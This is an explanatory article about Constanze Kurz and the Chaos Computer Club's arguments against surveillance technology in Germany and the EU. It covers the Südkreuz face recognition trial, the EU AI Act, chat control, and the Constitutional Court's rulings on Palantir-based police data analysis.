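# Constanze Kurz and the Chaos Computer Club on AI surveillance and automation

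## Who Constanze Kurz is and where she makes her arguments

Constanze Kurz (born 1974) is a German computer scientist, author and journalist. She works for netzpolitik.org, a Berlin news site on digital rights, and is a volunteer spokesperson of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), Europe's largest association of hackers. She writes and speaks about what happens when a state or a company lets a machine make judgements about people, such as whether a face in a railway station belongs to a wanted man or whether a private message contains something criminal.

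Much of the work attributed to Kurz is joint work. She wrote her best-known books with Frank Rieger, who has also been a CCC spokesperson, and her analyses for Germany's highest court have co-authors. The club also publishes a good deal that she may not have worked on.

### The Chaos Computer Club

Wau Holland and a few others founded the CCC in West Berlin on 12 September 1981, in the offices of the newspaper *Die Tageszeitung*. It is a registered association with chapters across the German-speaking countries, had about 7,700 members in 2018 and holds a large congress every year. It became famous in 1984 for exploiting a security flaw in Bildschirmtext, the post office's online service. The club had given the operator proof of the flaw, but the operator kept telling the public the system was safe, so the hackers used the flaw to move 134,000 marks from a Hamburg bank to the club. They returned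 the money the next day in front of the press.

The club still works in much the same way. In October 2011 it published an analysis of police spyware. The Federal Constitutional Court had allowed the police to use such programs only to tap internet telephone calls, but the CCC found that this one could also take screenshots and load and run any code its operators chose. The Interior Ministry denied that the Federal Criminal Police Office had used it, but the denial did not cover state police forces. CCC members have also fooled fingerprint and iris readers with copies.

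Demonstrations like these give the club's spokespeople a credibility that most campaigners lack. But some of Kurz's arguments are about things that nobody can demonstrate on a stage, such as what a ministry will do with a database in ten years' time.

The CCC's spokespeople are unpaid, and more than one serves at a time. They explain the club's findings and political demands to outsiders and report on the club's year to its members. Pretalx's *Constanze Kurz* lists examples of this work from the December 2018 congress. Kurz spoke about new police laws with Marie Bröckling and about political microtargeting with Ingo Dachwitz. She also presented the CCC's annual review with four others, covering topics from biometric video surveillance to house searches.

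### Research, parliament and the Constitutional Court

Kurz studied economics in Berlin before she turned to computer science. According to *Dr. Constanze Kurz*, a profile by the speakers' agency London Speaker Bureau, she wrote her doctorate on voting computers and electronic voting systems, worked as a researcher at Humboldt University and later led projects at HTW Berlin, a university of applied sciences. KrimDok's library catalogue entry, *Kurz, Constanze 1974-*, lists her research fields at Humboldt as surveillance technology, data retention, voting computers and the ethics of computing. She has continued to work on ethics, and her page in the dblp bibliography, *Constanze Kurz*, lists her as a co-author of "Gewissensbits", a long-running series on the subject in the journal *Informatik Spektrum*.

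From 2010 to 2013, Kurz sat on the Bundestag's inquiry commission "Internet and Digital Society". In an inquiry commission, members of parliament and outside experts prepare for later legislation. The parliamentary groups choose the experts, and the Left Party chose Kurz, according to London Speaker Bureau. In 2015 she joined netzpolitik.org.

The Constitutional Court has consulted her more often than most computer scientists could hope for. Whistleblower-Netzwerk's *Dr. Constanze Kurz* names five matters:

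- Voting computers, the subject of her thesis. In 2009 the court ruled against the machines that some voters had used in the 2005 federal election, because citizens could not check the count without technical knowledge.
- Data retention, meaning a duty on telephone and internet companies to store everybody's connection data in case the police want it later.
- The anti-terror database, which police forces and intelligence services share.
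- Legal provisions on hacking.
- The BKA Act, the law on the Federal Criminal Police Office, including its power to enter suspects' computers secretly.

*Constanze Kurz*, a Chaos Computer Club speaker page for one of the congresses, describes her role a little more exactly, saying she "co-authored technical analyses" for the judges. Such analyses are expert evidence about how a system works and what its operators could do with it. The court does the legal weighing, and a ruling that pleased the critics does not prove that the judges took their reasons from her. She appeared before the court again in 2022, on police data analysis.

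### Informational self-determination

Much of her work on surveillance rests on the legal idea of informational self-determination, the right to decide, in principle, how others obtain and use one's personal data. The constitution does not name this right. The Constitutional Court derived it from human dignity and the free development of the personality in a judgment of 15 December 1983 on a planned census. The judges held that it rules out a society in which citizens can no longer know "who knows what about them, when and on what occasion" (translated). They were concerned with conduct as well as secrets, because people who suspect they are being recorded may stop doing lawful things, such as going to a demonstration.

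A woman collecting a prescription willingly tells the pharmacist which medicine she takes, because the pharmacist has to know. If the pharmacy then passes that information to her employer, she loses her say over who uses it, even though it is true and she disclosed it herself. She agreed only to the pharmacy using it for her prescription, and the right protects her say over any other use or recipient.

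Parliament may restrict the right, but only by a clear statute that serves an overriding public interest and is proportionate to its aim. German disputes about surveillance therefore usually concern whether a statute covers the measure and whether the gain is worth the intrusion. In *Seehofer soll die Ergebnisse des Tests am Südkreuz transparent machen* (2018), Kurz asked Ulrich Schellenberg, president of the German Bar Association, about a face recognition trial at a Berlin station. The Interior Ministry had seen no need for a legal basis because it had recruited volunteers. Schellenberg replied that his association objected mainly to the live operation that would follow, for which no statute existed and in which people passing the cameras could no longer be considered volunteers. As in the pharmacy case, consent to one use does not extend to another.

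### "Die Datenfresser"

Kurz and Rieger set out their general case in *Die Datenfresser* ("The Data Eaters"), published by S. Fischer in 2011. They begin with the economics of large websites, which need halls full of servers that last no more than three years, and staff who account for more than two thirds of the costs. Hardly any site can charge a fee when a competitor one click away charges nothing, so companies take information about their users in place of payment. To show where that leads, they invent MyBelovedPet.com, a social network for pet owners that three weary management consultants think up in a pub.

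The pet site collects information about people in stages. When somebody first visits, it stores a cookie on her computer, a small file containing a long number with no name attached. The number lets the site recognise the same browser next time and record that this visitor prefers cats to horses. Advertising firms then place their own cookies through the site. Because they do the same on many other sites, they can follow one number from the pet forum to a page of cat pictures and on to a search for a vet. The site also collects whatever she types into her profile.

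By this point the missing name is a small obstacle. Kurz and Rieger point out that sex, postcode and date of birth give a good chance of finding the person in some existing database. A rough calculation supports this. A postcode area with 10,000 residents has about 5,000 women. Eighty years of possible birthdays make some 29,000 dates, so most dates belong to no woman in the area, and most of the others belong to exactly one. The book also points out how few people in any postcode are 42, keep an Angora cat and subscribe to a magazine for pedigree cat lovers. The harm comes from combining facts that are not very secret on their own. This seems to me the most solid step in the book, because it doesn't assume that anybody has bad intentions.

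When one of the founders tries to sell the site's e-mail addresses, she learns that the going rate is 25 cents per megabyte. User profiles are worth much more. Investors sort the users into groups by how long they stay on the site and how much they reveal. When a publishing group buys the company, it pays 26 euros per user for the most active group, nine euros for the next and very little for the rest, a total of nine million euros for almost half a million members. The two main investors triple their money. Each founder gets just under 300,000 euros, slightly more than another three years of consulting would have brought. The buyer has also bought the site's main rival, and it begins merging both sets of users with its own magazine subscribers.

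In the story, the second investor puts in a million euros on condition that the founders double the number of users and triple the revenue from each within six months. If they fail, the investor takes a larger share of the firm. The founders' decisions about data follow from that pressure, not from anyone's plan to spy on pet owners.

Three officers of the state criminal police visit the office without a court order and ask to see the company's data because they are looking for people who stage dog fights. The founders hesitate, but they give in after the banker handling their application for half a million euros of public investment tells one of them, on a golf course, that he would appreciate some help for the police. Later the technical director, tired of the interruptions, sends the officers a password. This gives the police access to data the company gathered to sell cat litter, without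 review by a judge.

Kurz and Rieger say that the firm is fictional only on the surface and that every episode happened, in this form or a very similar one, at real companies, but they don't name the companies. This hardly matters for the cookies, since anyone can look at the files in a browser, but it matters a lot for the police story, which is by far the most serious accusation in the chapter. A reader cannot tell whether such informal access was common in 2011 or whether Kurz and Rieger had heard of it once.

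Kurz and Rieger were already discussing artificial intelligence in 2011. Learning programs improve, they write, because every search and every reaction is a hint about how to do better next time: "We ourselves supply the data feed for perfecting 'artificial intelligence'" (translated; inner quotation marks in the original). Their examples were search engines and book recommendations. The point has become more relevant with language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text that people put online for other reasons. A later chapter covers scoring and the prediction of behaviour. Hügel (2011), in *Constanze Kurz, Frank Rieger*, a review for the magazine of the computer scientists' association FIfF, says it is about two sorts of algorithm, those that streamline work and those that enrich stores of data, and that both make companies and human labour more profitable. Kurz and Rieger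 wrote about the first sort at length two years later in *Arbeitsfrei*.

Kurz and Rieger also answer people who say they have "nothing to hide". They reply that everyone has something to hide, and that the only question is from whom. Hügel gives the examples of habits that go unnoticed in a city but can make someone an outcast in a village, and of an illness that could end a career if the employer heard of it. More interesting opponents believe in "post-privacy" and hope that people would become more equal if everybody could see everything about everybody. Kurz and Rieger object that this works only if everyone takes part, and that a state or a corporation would still have far more power than a citizen to act on what it knows. They add that the most vocal advocates of post-privacy earn money from it and guard their own data closely. They may be right about this, but their argument about power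 is stronger, because the idea could be right even if its supporters are greedy.

They warn against taking comfort in the faults of current biometric systems, because those systems will improve. Critics of surveillance have not always heeded this warning. Anyone who opposes face recognition only because it makes mistakes will have to drop that objection once the technology becomes accurate.

Their advice is more modest than their diagnosis. They suggest that readers learn roughly how the technology works, ask who earns money from a service and decide what they want to keep to themselves. They also set up a website with tips on encryption, anonymisation programs and privacy settings. They call for new social norms and rules, but the chapter on the pet site MyBelovedPet.com ends by leaving it to each individual to decide how much to reveal. If investors' demands drive the data collection, as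 the same chapter argues, one careful user changes very little. Legislation has since provided some protections that individuals could not secure on their own. MyBelovedPet.com offers its members no way to delete an account, and they remark that nobody is surprised by this any more. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, people can demand that a company erase their data, though there are exceptions.

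Hügel began his review by wondering whether there were already enough books on data protection, and ended by recommending this one. He was a friendly reader; Kurz sits on FIfF's advisory board today. The book also reached people outside such circles through a second edition, *Die Datenfresser* (2011), from the Bundeszentrale für Politische Bildung, the federal agency for civic education. A public authority was therefore distributing a book that complains of the state's "greed for storage" (translated).

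### The newspaper column and the podcast

Kurz reached a still wider audience through her column "Aus dem Maschinenraum" ("From the Engine Room"), which ran every two weeks from 2010 to 2019 in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, one of Germany's leading national newspapers. *Dr. Constanze Kurz*, a conference profile from DIGITAL X, lists the column's themes as security gaps and monopolies in new technology, and democratic alternatives to them. The newspaper ran it in the feuilleton, the arts and ideas pages, whose readers might never open a computer magazine. She takes the same sceptical tone in her lectures, one of which is titled "Zauberwerk Künstliche Intelligenz?" (roughly, "Artificial Intelligence, a Work of Magic?").

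Rieger and the programmer Felix von Leitner, known as Fefe, make the podcast "Alternativlos" ("No Alternative"), though it is sometimes credited to Kurz as well, presumably because of her books with Rieger. London Speaker Bureau's profile of Rieger lists the two men as the makers and says Deutschlandradio chose the show as political podcast of the year in 2011. The views in *ALT041* (Frank and Fefe, 2017), which spends almost three hours on cryptocurrencies, artificial intelligence and responsibility, are therefore theirs and should not be attributed to Kurz.

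## Scanning faces and messages: the Südkreuz test, the EU AI Act and chat control

### Copied fingerprints, irises and veins

The CCC's early criticism of biometrics was mostly about manufacturers and ministries using fingerprints and irises as keys. Club members responded by copying them in public. Jan Krissler, a Berlin security researcher known as starbug, did most of this work. In March 2008 the club's magazine published a fingerprint of Wolfgang Schäuble, the interior minister, who was promoting fingerprints in passports. In September 2013 Krissler fooled the fingerprint reader of Apple's iPhone 5s within days of its release. At the club's congress in December 2014 he presented a fingerprint of the defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, showing that a print could be copied without getting near the person. He fooled the iris scanner of Samsung's Galaxy S8 in May 2017, and in December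 2018 he and Julian Albrecht fooled scanners that read the veins of the hand.

Speaking for the club in 2013, Frank Rieger, Kurz's co-author, argued that a fingerprint makes a bad key because people leave it behind wherever they go and cannot replace it as they would a password.

Face recognition on a phone checks whether one person is who she claims to be, and she wants the check to succeed. A camera in a station instead compares thousands of strangers with a list of wanted people, and its mistakes affect people who never asked to be checked.

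### The trial at Südkreuz station

On 1 August 2017 the Federal Police began testing face recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz railway station. The federal government (Bundesregierung) described the design in *Polizeiliche biometriegestützte Identifizierung von Personen über biometrische Gesichtsdaten* (2017), its written answer to questions from the Green group in parliament. The police rented software from three manufacturers and connected it to cameras that the railway company, Deutsche Bahn, had already installed. They built a database with photographs of 275 volunteers who regularly used the station, and marked the recognition area so that other travellers could walk round it.

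The volunteers carried radio chips, and a separate system logged when each of them crossed the area. The police could then compare the software's reports with this log. If the log contained a hundred crossings and the software reported eighty of them, the hit rate was 80 per cent.

The Greens asked what recognition rate would count as a success. The government replied that success "does not depend on specific recognition rates" (translated). The Interior Ministry would call the trial a success if it found "significant added value" (translated) for the work of the Federal Police. In her 2018 interview with Ulrich Schellenberg, the bar association's president, Kurz asked him about this answer. Schellenberg said it was unclear when such added value would exist, and he suspected that the ministry meant to sell the project as a success whatever the numbers were.

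The government's position has some merit, since there is no natural pass mark and software that finds only half of the wanted people might still help. But the trial could not measure how much the software would add to police work either. The volunteers were not wanted for anything, so no match led to an arrest, and nobody could compare the software with the same number of officers on patrol.

Schellenberg's other example is weaker. He said that Anis Amri, who drove a lorry into a Berlin Christmas market in 2016, had deliberately let a station camera film him, and that facial recognition would therefore not have prevented an attack. But the camera filmed Amri after the attack, while he was escaping, so a live alarm might have helped the police catch him before he left the country.

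The trial was meant to last six months, but the interior minister, Thomas de Maizière, extended it to a year. He reported an interim hit rate above 70 per cent and a false alarm rate below 1 per cent. The final results came out in October 2018 under his successor, Horst Seehofer. DW's *German controversy over video surveillance* (2019) reports that the ministry gave an average hit rate of 80 per cent and said the software had wrongly flagged one person in 1,000. Seehofer said the system had proved itself well enough for broad use.

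The CCC disputed this the same month. It objected that the favourable figures relied on combining the three systems, which performed worse individually, and that the test conditions were easier than those in everyday policing. Endstation's *Zum Abschlussbericht Südkreuz* (2018), a statement by campaigners against the trial, made similar objections and called the combination a conjuring trick that turned three bad systems into one good one.

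A combined hit rate means little without the false alarm rate for the same combination. In an invented example, three systems each recognise 60 per cent of wanted people and wrongly flag one passer-by in 1,000, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the police act on an alarm from any of the systems, the hit rate rises to about 94 per cent, but the false alarms triple. If they act only when all three agree, the false alarms almost vanish, but the hit rate drops to about 22 per cent.

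The volunteers were also a problem, because the police had attracted them with vouchers and prize draws and they had little reason to hide. The Federal Criminal Police Office had tried face recognition at Mainz station about ten years earlier, and FIfF wrote in 2017 that such trials had failed largely because people did not look towards the camera. Endstation pointed out that the police had not tested people who avoid recognition, for instance by covering part of their face, although they were the supposed targets. Südkreuz was also modern and well lit.

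The Greens had asked the government for a breakdown of the volunteers by sex, nationality and skin colour, but its answer contained none. A year later the ministry said it knew of no discriminatory tendencies in the trial. Outsiders could not check this because they did not know who the volunteers were.

The Bundesministerium des Innern defended the test in *Einsatz und Rechtsgrundlage von intelligenter Videoüberwachung* (2018), an answer to the liberal FDP. It said the test had lasted a whole year and so covered every season and all kinds of weather and light. It also said the software had compared faces with a test database, without identifying everybody who walked past. The police considered the software a good tool to support their searches, and the ministry repeated that success did not depend on recognition rates alone. The ministry promised to propose a specific law before any live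 operation without consent.

### Ninety false alarms a day

About 90,000 people a day pass through Südkreuz, according to a round figure common in the debate. At the ministry's own rate of one false alarm per 1,000 people, the software would produce 90 false alarms a day, or one every sixteen minutes. The 90,000 figure is less reliable than the rate because it counts travellers, not all of whom cross the area the cameras cover.

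According to Endstation, the Federal Police hoped to watch for some 600 Islamists it considered capable of an attack. If these people travelled like everyone else in a country of 83 million, about two of them would pass through Südkreuz every three days. With a hit rate of 80 per cent, the software would find roughly one of them every two days and raise 180 false alarms in that time.

Even this estimate is generous, because some of the 600 would be in prison or abroad, and a list of 600 is more than twice as long as the trial's list of 275. The more faces on the list, the more chances the software has to mistake a stranger for someone on it. If false alarms rise in proportion to the list's length, Südkreuz would have nearly 200 a day.

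An officer can compare 90 pairs of pictures in a shift without much trouble, and an alarm is not an arrest. But when more than 99 alarms in 100 are false, the officer may start dismissing them without looking properly and miss the rare real match, or may trust the software and stop innocent travellers. Automation bias, the tendency to question a machine's result less than a colleague's, makes the second mistake more likely.

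A shorter watch list produces fewer false alarms. A search for one kidnapped child puts a single face in the database, and on the same assumptions the station would see about one false alarm every three days. False alarms are therefore a strong argument against a permanent watch list but a weak one against a short search for one person. The remaining objection is that the software still has to measure the face of everyone who walks past.

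### What the EU AI Act permits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in application since 2 February 2025, prohibits the police from using live biometric identification at a distance in publicly accessible places. It leaves three exceptions, and in each the use must be strictly necessary:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
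- finding suspects in serious crimes from a fixed list, which includes murder, rape and armed robbery, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The police may use these exceptions only if their country has passed a law allowing it and a court or an independent authority approves each use. In an emergency, they may start at once and apply for approval within 24 hours.

The Act has looser rules for searches of recorded footage. It permits them as a high-risk use, but the police generally need approval within 48 hours and a link to a particular crime, threat or missing person. Critics question this distinction because a recording of a demonstration can reveal who took part just as well as live footage can. Article 5 also prohibits building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or surveillance cameras.

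The CCC wants a complete ban. It belongs to the digital rights network EDRi, whose members campaign under the name Reclaim Your Face for the EU to outlaw biometric mass surveillance. If the law makes an exception for finding a kidnapped child within hours, the police need the cameras, software and trained staff in place beforehand. Once a state has paid for these, a later parliament can widen the list of permitted searches by changing a few lines of law. In her interview with Schellenberg, Kurz also questioned whether cameras with face recognition made sense at all in the search for terrorists.

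Governments and police respond by citing cases in which few people would want the cameras off, and the example of a kidnapped child came up in the German debate too. Dieter Romann, head of the Federal Police, said that face recognition made it easier to find criminals without special operations, DW reported. In 2026 members of the Bundestag pointed to more than 5,600 violent offences in stations and on trains the previous year. That figure is a stronger argument for staff and cameras than for face recognition, because most people who start a fight on a platform are not on any watch list.

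It is unclear how Germany's Constitutional Court would rule on facial recognition. *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Public Sector*, a scholarly study, notes that the court had not yet done so and looks for guidance in the court's decision on number-plate scanning. In that decision, from December 2018, the judges held that a scan interferes with a driver's rights even when it finds no match and the police delete the data at once. The same reasoning applies with more force to face scans, which people cannot avoid by leaving their car at home.

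### The Federal Police Act of 2026

Germany passed its own law eight years after the Südkreuz trial. The Bundestag voted on it in July 2026 but had to repeat the vote because the law needed a majority of all members, not just of those present. It passed on 25 September by 322 votes to 134, with 118 abstentions, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states, approved it, according to Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026).

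The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), the interior committee's version of the bill, sets out the conditions for live face recognition. The police may search for people who pose an urgent danger to life or to the security of the state, people who are likely, based on facts, to commit a terrorist offence, and certain victims and missing people. A court must order each search, for at most 72 hours at a time, and can extend the order. Two trained officers must check every match separately, or one if there is no time. If they find that the software has identified the wrong person, they may not store the data.

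Several of these rules address objections raised in 2018. The police must document the number of false matches and, together with a research institution, evaluate how effective the system is and how it affects people's rights. But the evaluation period begins only two years after the first system goes into use. A search for one missing person keeps the list short, but the law sets no maximum for the number of suspected future terrorists whom courts may add. If enough orders run at once, false matches would again be on the scale of the 600 a day calculated for Südkreuz.

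### Behaviour scanners

The same law permits behaviour scanners, software that flags movements without necessarily identifying anyone. The idea goes back to the second part of the Südkreuz project, in which Deutsche Bahn and the police wanted software to detect abandoned luggage, people lying on the ground, crowds and people entering closed areas. That test began in June 2019 and used no face recognition.

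Under the 2026 law the Federal Police may use software to search video for movements and locations that suggest a crime, for weapons and for people in danger. They may not use biometric identification to detect these patterns. In its reasons, the committee mentions punches, people in railway tunnels, graffiti on trains and passengers who stagger or crawl. An officer must check each alarm. If there is a danger, the software may then follow the person from camera to camera. The law's section on behaviour does not require a court order.

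Critics sometimes underrate the argument for this. Nobody can watch thousands of camera feeds at once, and software that detects somebody lying on the tracks could save a life without identifying the person. A fall is also fairly easy to define.

Suspicious behaviour is much harder to define, and Kurz concentrated on this in a talk on 17 October 2026 at a congress of Jugend hackt, a programme for young coders. The announcement of her *Anonymität 404* (2026) lists "aimless wandering" and "repeated appearance" (both translated) as conduct that can trigger such systems. Neither is a crime, and both descriptions fit homeless people, teenagers with nowhere to go and passengers whose train is two hours late. People who know about the software may start walking as if they had a destination. The Constitutional Court worried about this kind of adjustment in its census judgment.

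For years Mannheim was the only German city with automated video surveillance of public places, until Frankfurt followed in 2025 (Schwarzbeck 2026, *Einer Demokratie unwürdig*). Local resistance has sometimes stopped such projects. Karlsruhe planned to have a private company assess people's behaviour on video and call the police if necessary, but dropped the plan in May 2021 after the CCC's local chapter intervened, according to EDRi's *New win against biometric mass surveillance in Germany*.

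Thuringia's government wants to go further with a new police law. The Chaos Computer Club's August statement, *Polizeigesetz* (2026), lists face recognition, behaviour scanners and automated data analysis among the planned powers. Software would search live footage from the state's cameras for patterns of behaviour, and several experts told the state parliament that the bill violates the constitution (Schwarzbeck, *Verfassungsrechtlich ist das nicht tragbar*, 2026). The government says it wants to modernise police work, but the state's police union considers the bill excessive and wants clear limits on AI surveillance, according to Schwarzbeck's *Polizeigewerkschaft kritisiert Polizeigesetz* (2026). Police unions usually welcome new powers, so this objection is harder to dismiss than one from the CCC.

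Federal and state politicians also want to let the police search the internet for faces. Jennissen (2026), in *KI für alle*, warns that this would turn the internet into a police database. The plan is also hard to reconcile with the AI Act. Software can compare one photograph with billions of others on demand only if somebody has already collected and indexed them, and Article 5 prohibits such indiscriminate collection.

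### Chat control

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse online. It would have let authorities order messaging services to search users' messages for known abuse images, new ones, and attempts by adults to groom children. Opponents call the plan chat control.

Services such as Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption. The sender's phone locks each message and only the recipient's phone can open it, so the company cannot search it. To obey such an order, the service would have to search on the phone itself, before the message is locked. To find known images, the app converts each picture into a short code that stays nearly the same when somebody shrinks or crops the picture, then compares it with a list of codes from known abuse images. New images are not on the list, so a trained program has to estimate how likely each one is to show abuse.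 To find grooming, it has to assess conversations. The service reports anything the software finds to a new EU centre, which forwards reports to the police unless they are obviously unfounded.

Kurz objects that this defeats the purpose of encryption. The cipher stays intact, but software has already examined the message on someone else's behalf. Phone owners also cannot check which images the codes stand for, so they have to trust that nobody adds a forbidden leaflet to the list. Supporters reply that the law would restrict the list to abuse material and that the comparison reveals nothing about pictures that do not match. This answer is reasonable as long as the law stays the same and every government with influence over the list respects it.

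Her objection about errors uses the same arithmetic as for Südkreuz, on a larger scale. If Europeans sent a billion pictures a day and the software wrongly flagged only one in 10,000, there would be 100,000 false reports a day. The flagged pictures would include beach holiday photos, pictures for the paediatrician and intimate photographs that teenagers send each other. Matching against known images goes wrong far less often, so her objection applies mainly to the search for new images and for grooming.

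Kurz also objects that chat control puts everyone under suspicion. The police normally need a reason to suspect someone before they may read that person's letters, whereas a general scan searches everyone's messages for one. At Südkreuz, people could avoid the cameras by walking around a marked area, but they would have no similar way to avoid a general scan.

Scanning is meant to protect children. Each abuse image records a real crime, and victims suffer again when strangers pass it on. Many investigations begin when a company voluntarily searches unencrypted messages and reports a user. The Federal Criminal Police Office received about 205,000 such reports in 2024 through a clearing house in the United States. Roughly half concerned nothing criminal under German law, so about 100,000 reports exposed people's private messages for nothing. The police might never have received the other 100,000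 or so without these searches. As more services encrypt their messages, companies will be able to search fewer of them, and opponents of chat control have no complete substitute. Undercover investigations and the deletion of known material help, but they do not reach images that circulate only in private chats.

The Commission's plan lost support in both EU lawmaking bodies. In November 2023 the European Parliament voted to limit scanning orders to suspects, with a judge's approval, and to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages. The member states argued for two more years. Germany's government said in October 2025 that it would not agree to scanning without suspicion, and in November the states settled on a position without compulsory scanning. They wanted to let companies continue scanning voluntarily, which an exception to EU privacy law had allowed only until 3 April 2026. Neither side's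 position therefore included a general duty to scan when they entered negotiations in 2026, although the member states' text would have the Commission examine later whether such a duty is necessary.

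## Police data analysis before the Federal Constitutional Court

Police can learn a good deal about people by combining data they already hold. In 2017 the state of Hesse bought software for this purpose, Gotham from the US company Palantir, which the Hesse police run under the name hessenDATA. Kurz gave the Constitutional Court her assessment of such software in person in 2022 and, with two co-authors, in writing in 2026.

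### How hessenDATA works

Hesse's interior minister told the judges that the platform automatically copied data from three police databases, according to the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Automated data analysis* (2023), the court's judgment on the software. POLAS contains data from criminal investigations, ComVor manages every case the police handle, and CRIME-ST holds data that officers may need for later investigations. The police also add the contents of seized phones, telexes between police stations, and telephone connection data, which can cover every phone logged on to a particular mast. They can bring in files from other states or countries on request, and material from social networks with a court order. The minister said the platform used no data from the domestic intelligence services and had no direct access to social networks.

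The software then links the copies by treating people, telephone numbers, cars and addresses as separate items and connecting those that occur in the same record. In an invented example, the police seize a drug dealer's phone and find a number in it. ComVor contains the same number because the number's owner once reported a stolen bicycle. An officer who opens the dealer's entry now sees the cyclist one link away and the cyclist's flatmate, who witnessed a car crash, two links away. The police already had all these facts, but without the software an officer would have had to search several systems and know what to look for.

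The system includes witnesses and victims because ComVor covers all cases, whatever a person's part in them. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a Berlin organisation that brings test cases on civil rights, points out in *Information and resources on automated data analysis* that witnessing an accident can be enough to be included. These records can help investigators because a burglary victim, for example, may have noted the number plate that connects two crimes. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that merging the records is a serious intrusion even before anyone runs a search, and that laws without storage limits are unconstitutional for that reason alone.

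At the time of the court's hearing, 2,099 people had access to hessenDATA, most of them criminal investigators. They used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In 2,000 of these, the police wanted to avert a danger. The other 12,000 were precautionary, meaning officers hoped to prevent serious crimes before any specific danger existed.

Hesse justified the software partly with the murders by the National Socialist Underground (NSU), a neo-Nazi group that killed ten people between 2000 and 2007. The police failed to identify the killers until 2011, and the state government argued that valuable clues go unnoticed when databases work independently of one another. Authorities did fail to pass information to one another in the NSU case. But the group murdered in six different states, and hessenDATA does not automatically take in other states' files. Investigators also spent years suspecting the victims'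 families and looking for links to organised crime, so software that searched their files would have found plenty of material to support those suspicions.

### The hearing and the judgment of 2023

People can often challenge a law before the Constitutional Court only after going through the lower courts. Franziska Görlitz, a lawyer at GFF, explains the exception in *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* (2026), an interview by Kurz and Elina Eickstädt. The police analyse data secretly, so people may never learn that they were affected. They can therefore challenge the law directly if they show that they are more likely than others to be included in the analysis. GFF and its partners did this with Hesse's law and a nearly identical one in Hamburg, which the police there had not yet used.

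On 20 December 2022 the court heard the complainants, both state governments and several expert third parties. The experts were the data protection commissioners of Hesse, Hamburg and the federation, and Kurz on behalf of the CCC. The judges later expressed some of the club's worries about opaque software, though they cite the EU's Court of Justice in their passage on self-learning systems.

The judges ruled on 16 February 2023 that both laws violated informational self-determination, but only where they allowed precautionary analysis. Such analysis accounted for six in seven of Hesse's cases. The judges declared Hamburg's provision void but let Hesse continue the practice until 30 September 2023 at the latest. Police there could analyse data this way only if facts suggested that somebody had already committed a particularly serious crime and that similar crimes endangering lives or the state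 would follow. They had to justify each search in writing and leave out data from telephone surveillance, undercover investigators and similarly intrusive sources.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht set a sliding scale for future laws. The more data a law lets the police use, and the more freedom it gives them in their methods, the more serious the danger must be. If a law sets few limits, the police may analyse data only to protect particularly weighty interests, such as human life, and only when those interests face at least a sufficiently identifiable danger. Parliament can lower this threshold by narrowing the analysis, for instance by excluding biometric data or data about bystanders, or by limiting the software to looking up one suspect's details in a few databases. An open search for statistical oddities is much more intrusive, because it can cast suspicion on people the police had no reason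 to look at. The judges were most wary of software that rates how dangerous a particular person is.

The judges did not reject the software itself. They accepted that it serves a legitimate purpose and can produce leads that officers could not find as effectively by milder means. They also counted in the states' favour that the matching takes seconds and has no consequences for people who produce no match. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, notes that in almost three dozen earlier decisions the court had likewise demanded changes to new police powers without forbidding them.

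The court left many questions open because the complainants had not argued them in enough detail. The judges did not examine the rules on averting dangers, or whether the laws limited the use of data to the purposes for which the police had collected it. They also did not decide whether the existing safeguards were enough for self-learning systems, though they said the police may use such systems only with special procedural protections.

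Both sides could find support in the judgment. A paper submitted to the Landtag NRW, the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, described it as confirming that the police could use the software to avert dangers. Dirk Peglow, chairman of the detectives' association BDK, urged interior ministers to quickly pass rules that complied with the constitution, saying that officers were fighting criminal networks with twenty-year-old methods.

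### A law that leaves the method open

Hesse rewrote its law in 2023 and removed restrictions on artificial intelligence in December 2024. Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) wrote the CCC's opinion for the new proceedings, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, dated 27 March 2026. The club is a party to the wider dispute as well as an expert. It supports GFF's complaint against Bavaria's law, and Kurz has given talks on Palantir with Görlitz.

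Their main objection is that the law does not determine what the software may do. "Automated data analysis" could mean a simple look-up or a self-learning program that weighs millions of connections. Parliament has not specified which links count as relevant or how certain a match must be, so how deeply the police intrude depends on the settings and the supplier. Kurz and her co-authors write that the law lets some technical system manipulate data "to find out something or other" (translated), provided the result passes as reliable and non-discriminatory.

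Lawmakers can fairly reply that a statute prescribing particular algorithms would soon be out of date, and the court allows parliament to leave details to the authorities. But the court also requires parliament itself to set the basic limits on data and methods. Hesse's law states that the analysis may be more complex when the occasion is more serious, which is more a principle than a limit. North Rhine-Westphalia showed that a clearer rule was possible. According to the paper submitted to the state's parliament, its police law at the time prohibited software from independently searching for connections by statistical methods.

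The limits on data are also loose. The law excludes information from bugged homes and from full searches of hacked computers, but it admits almost everything else the police hold, including the contents of seized phones. Officers may not connect the platform directly to the internet, but they may import any amount of stored internet data. Kurz and colleagues cite research by journalists who found that Hesse did not reduce the data after the 2023 judgment and only hid some results from users. Hiding results may still matter, since the judges said that restricting access makes the intrusion less severe. But it does not help much if, as argued in the opinion, the software evaluates everyone's data in the background whenever the system changes, because the analysis of people who match no search would then not end after a few seconds.

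Palantir usually responds to criticism about data by saying that its customers choose what goes into the software. This is true in Hesse, and complaints about the sources should be directed to the state's parliament and police. But this response does not address the objection to undefined methods.

The opinion pays particular attention to psychiatric patients. Under another Hesse law, hospitals must tell the police before they release someone confined as a danger to others, if there are signs that the person could become dangerous again. They must also send the information needed to assess the risk. The police may have good reason to want this warning, but Kurz and her co-authors object that the information can then enter hessenDATA, where an officer investigating something else may find it. They want the law to keep all health data out of the analysis.

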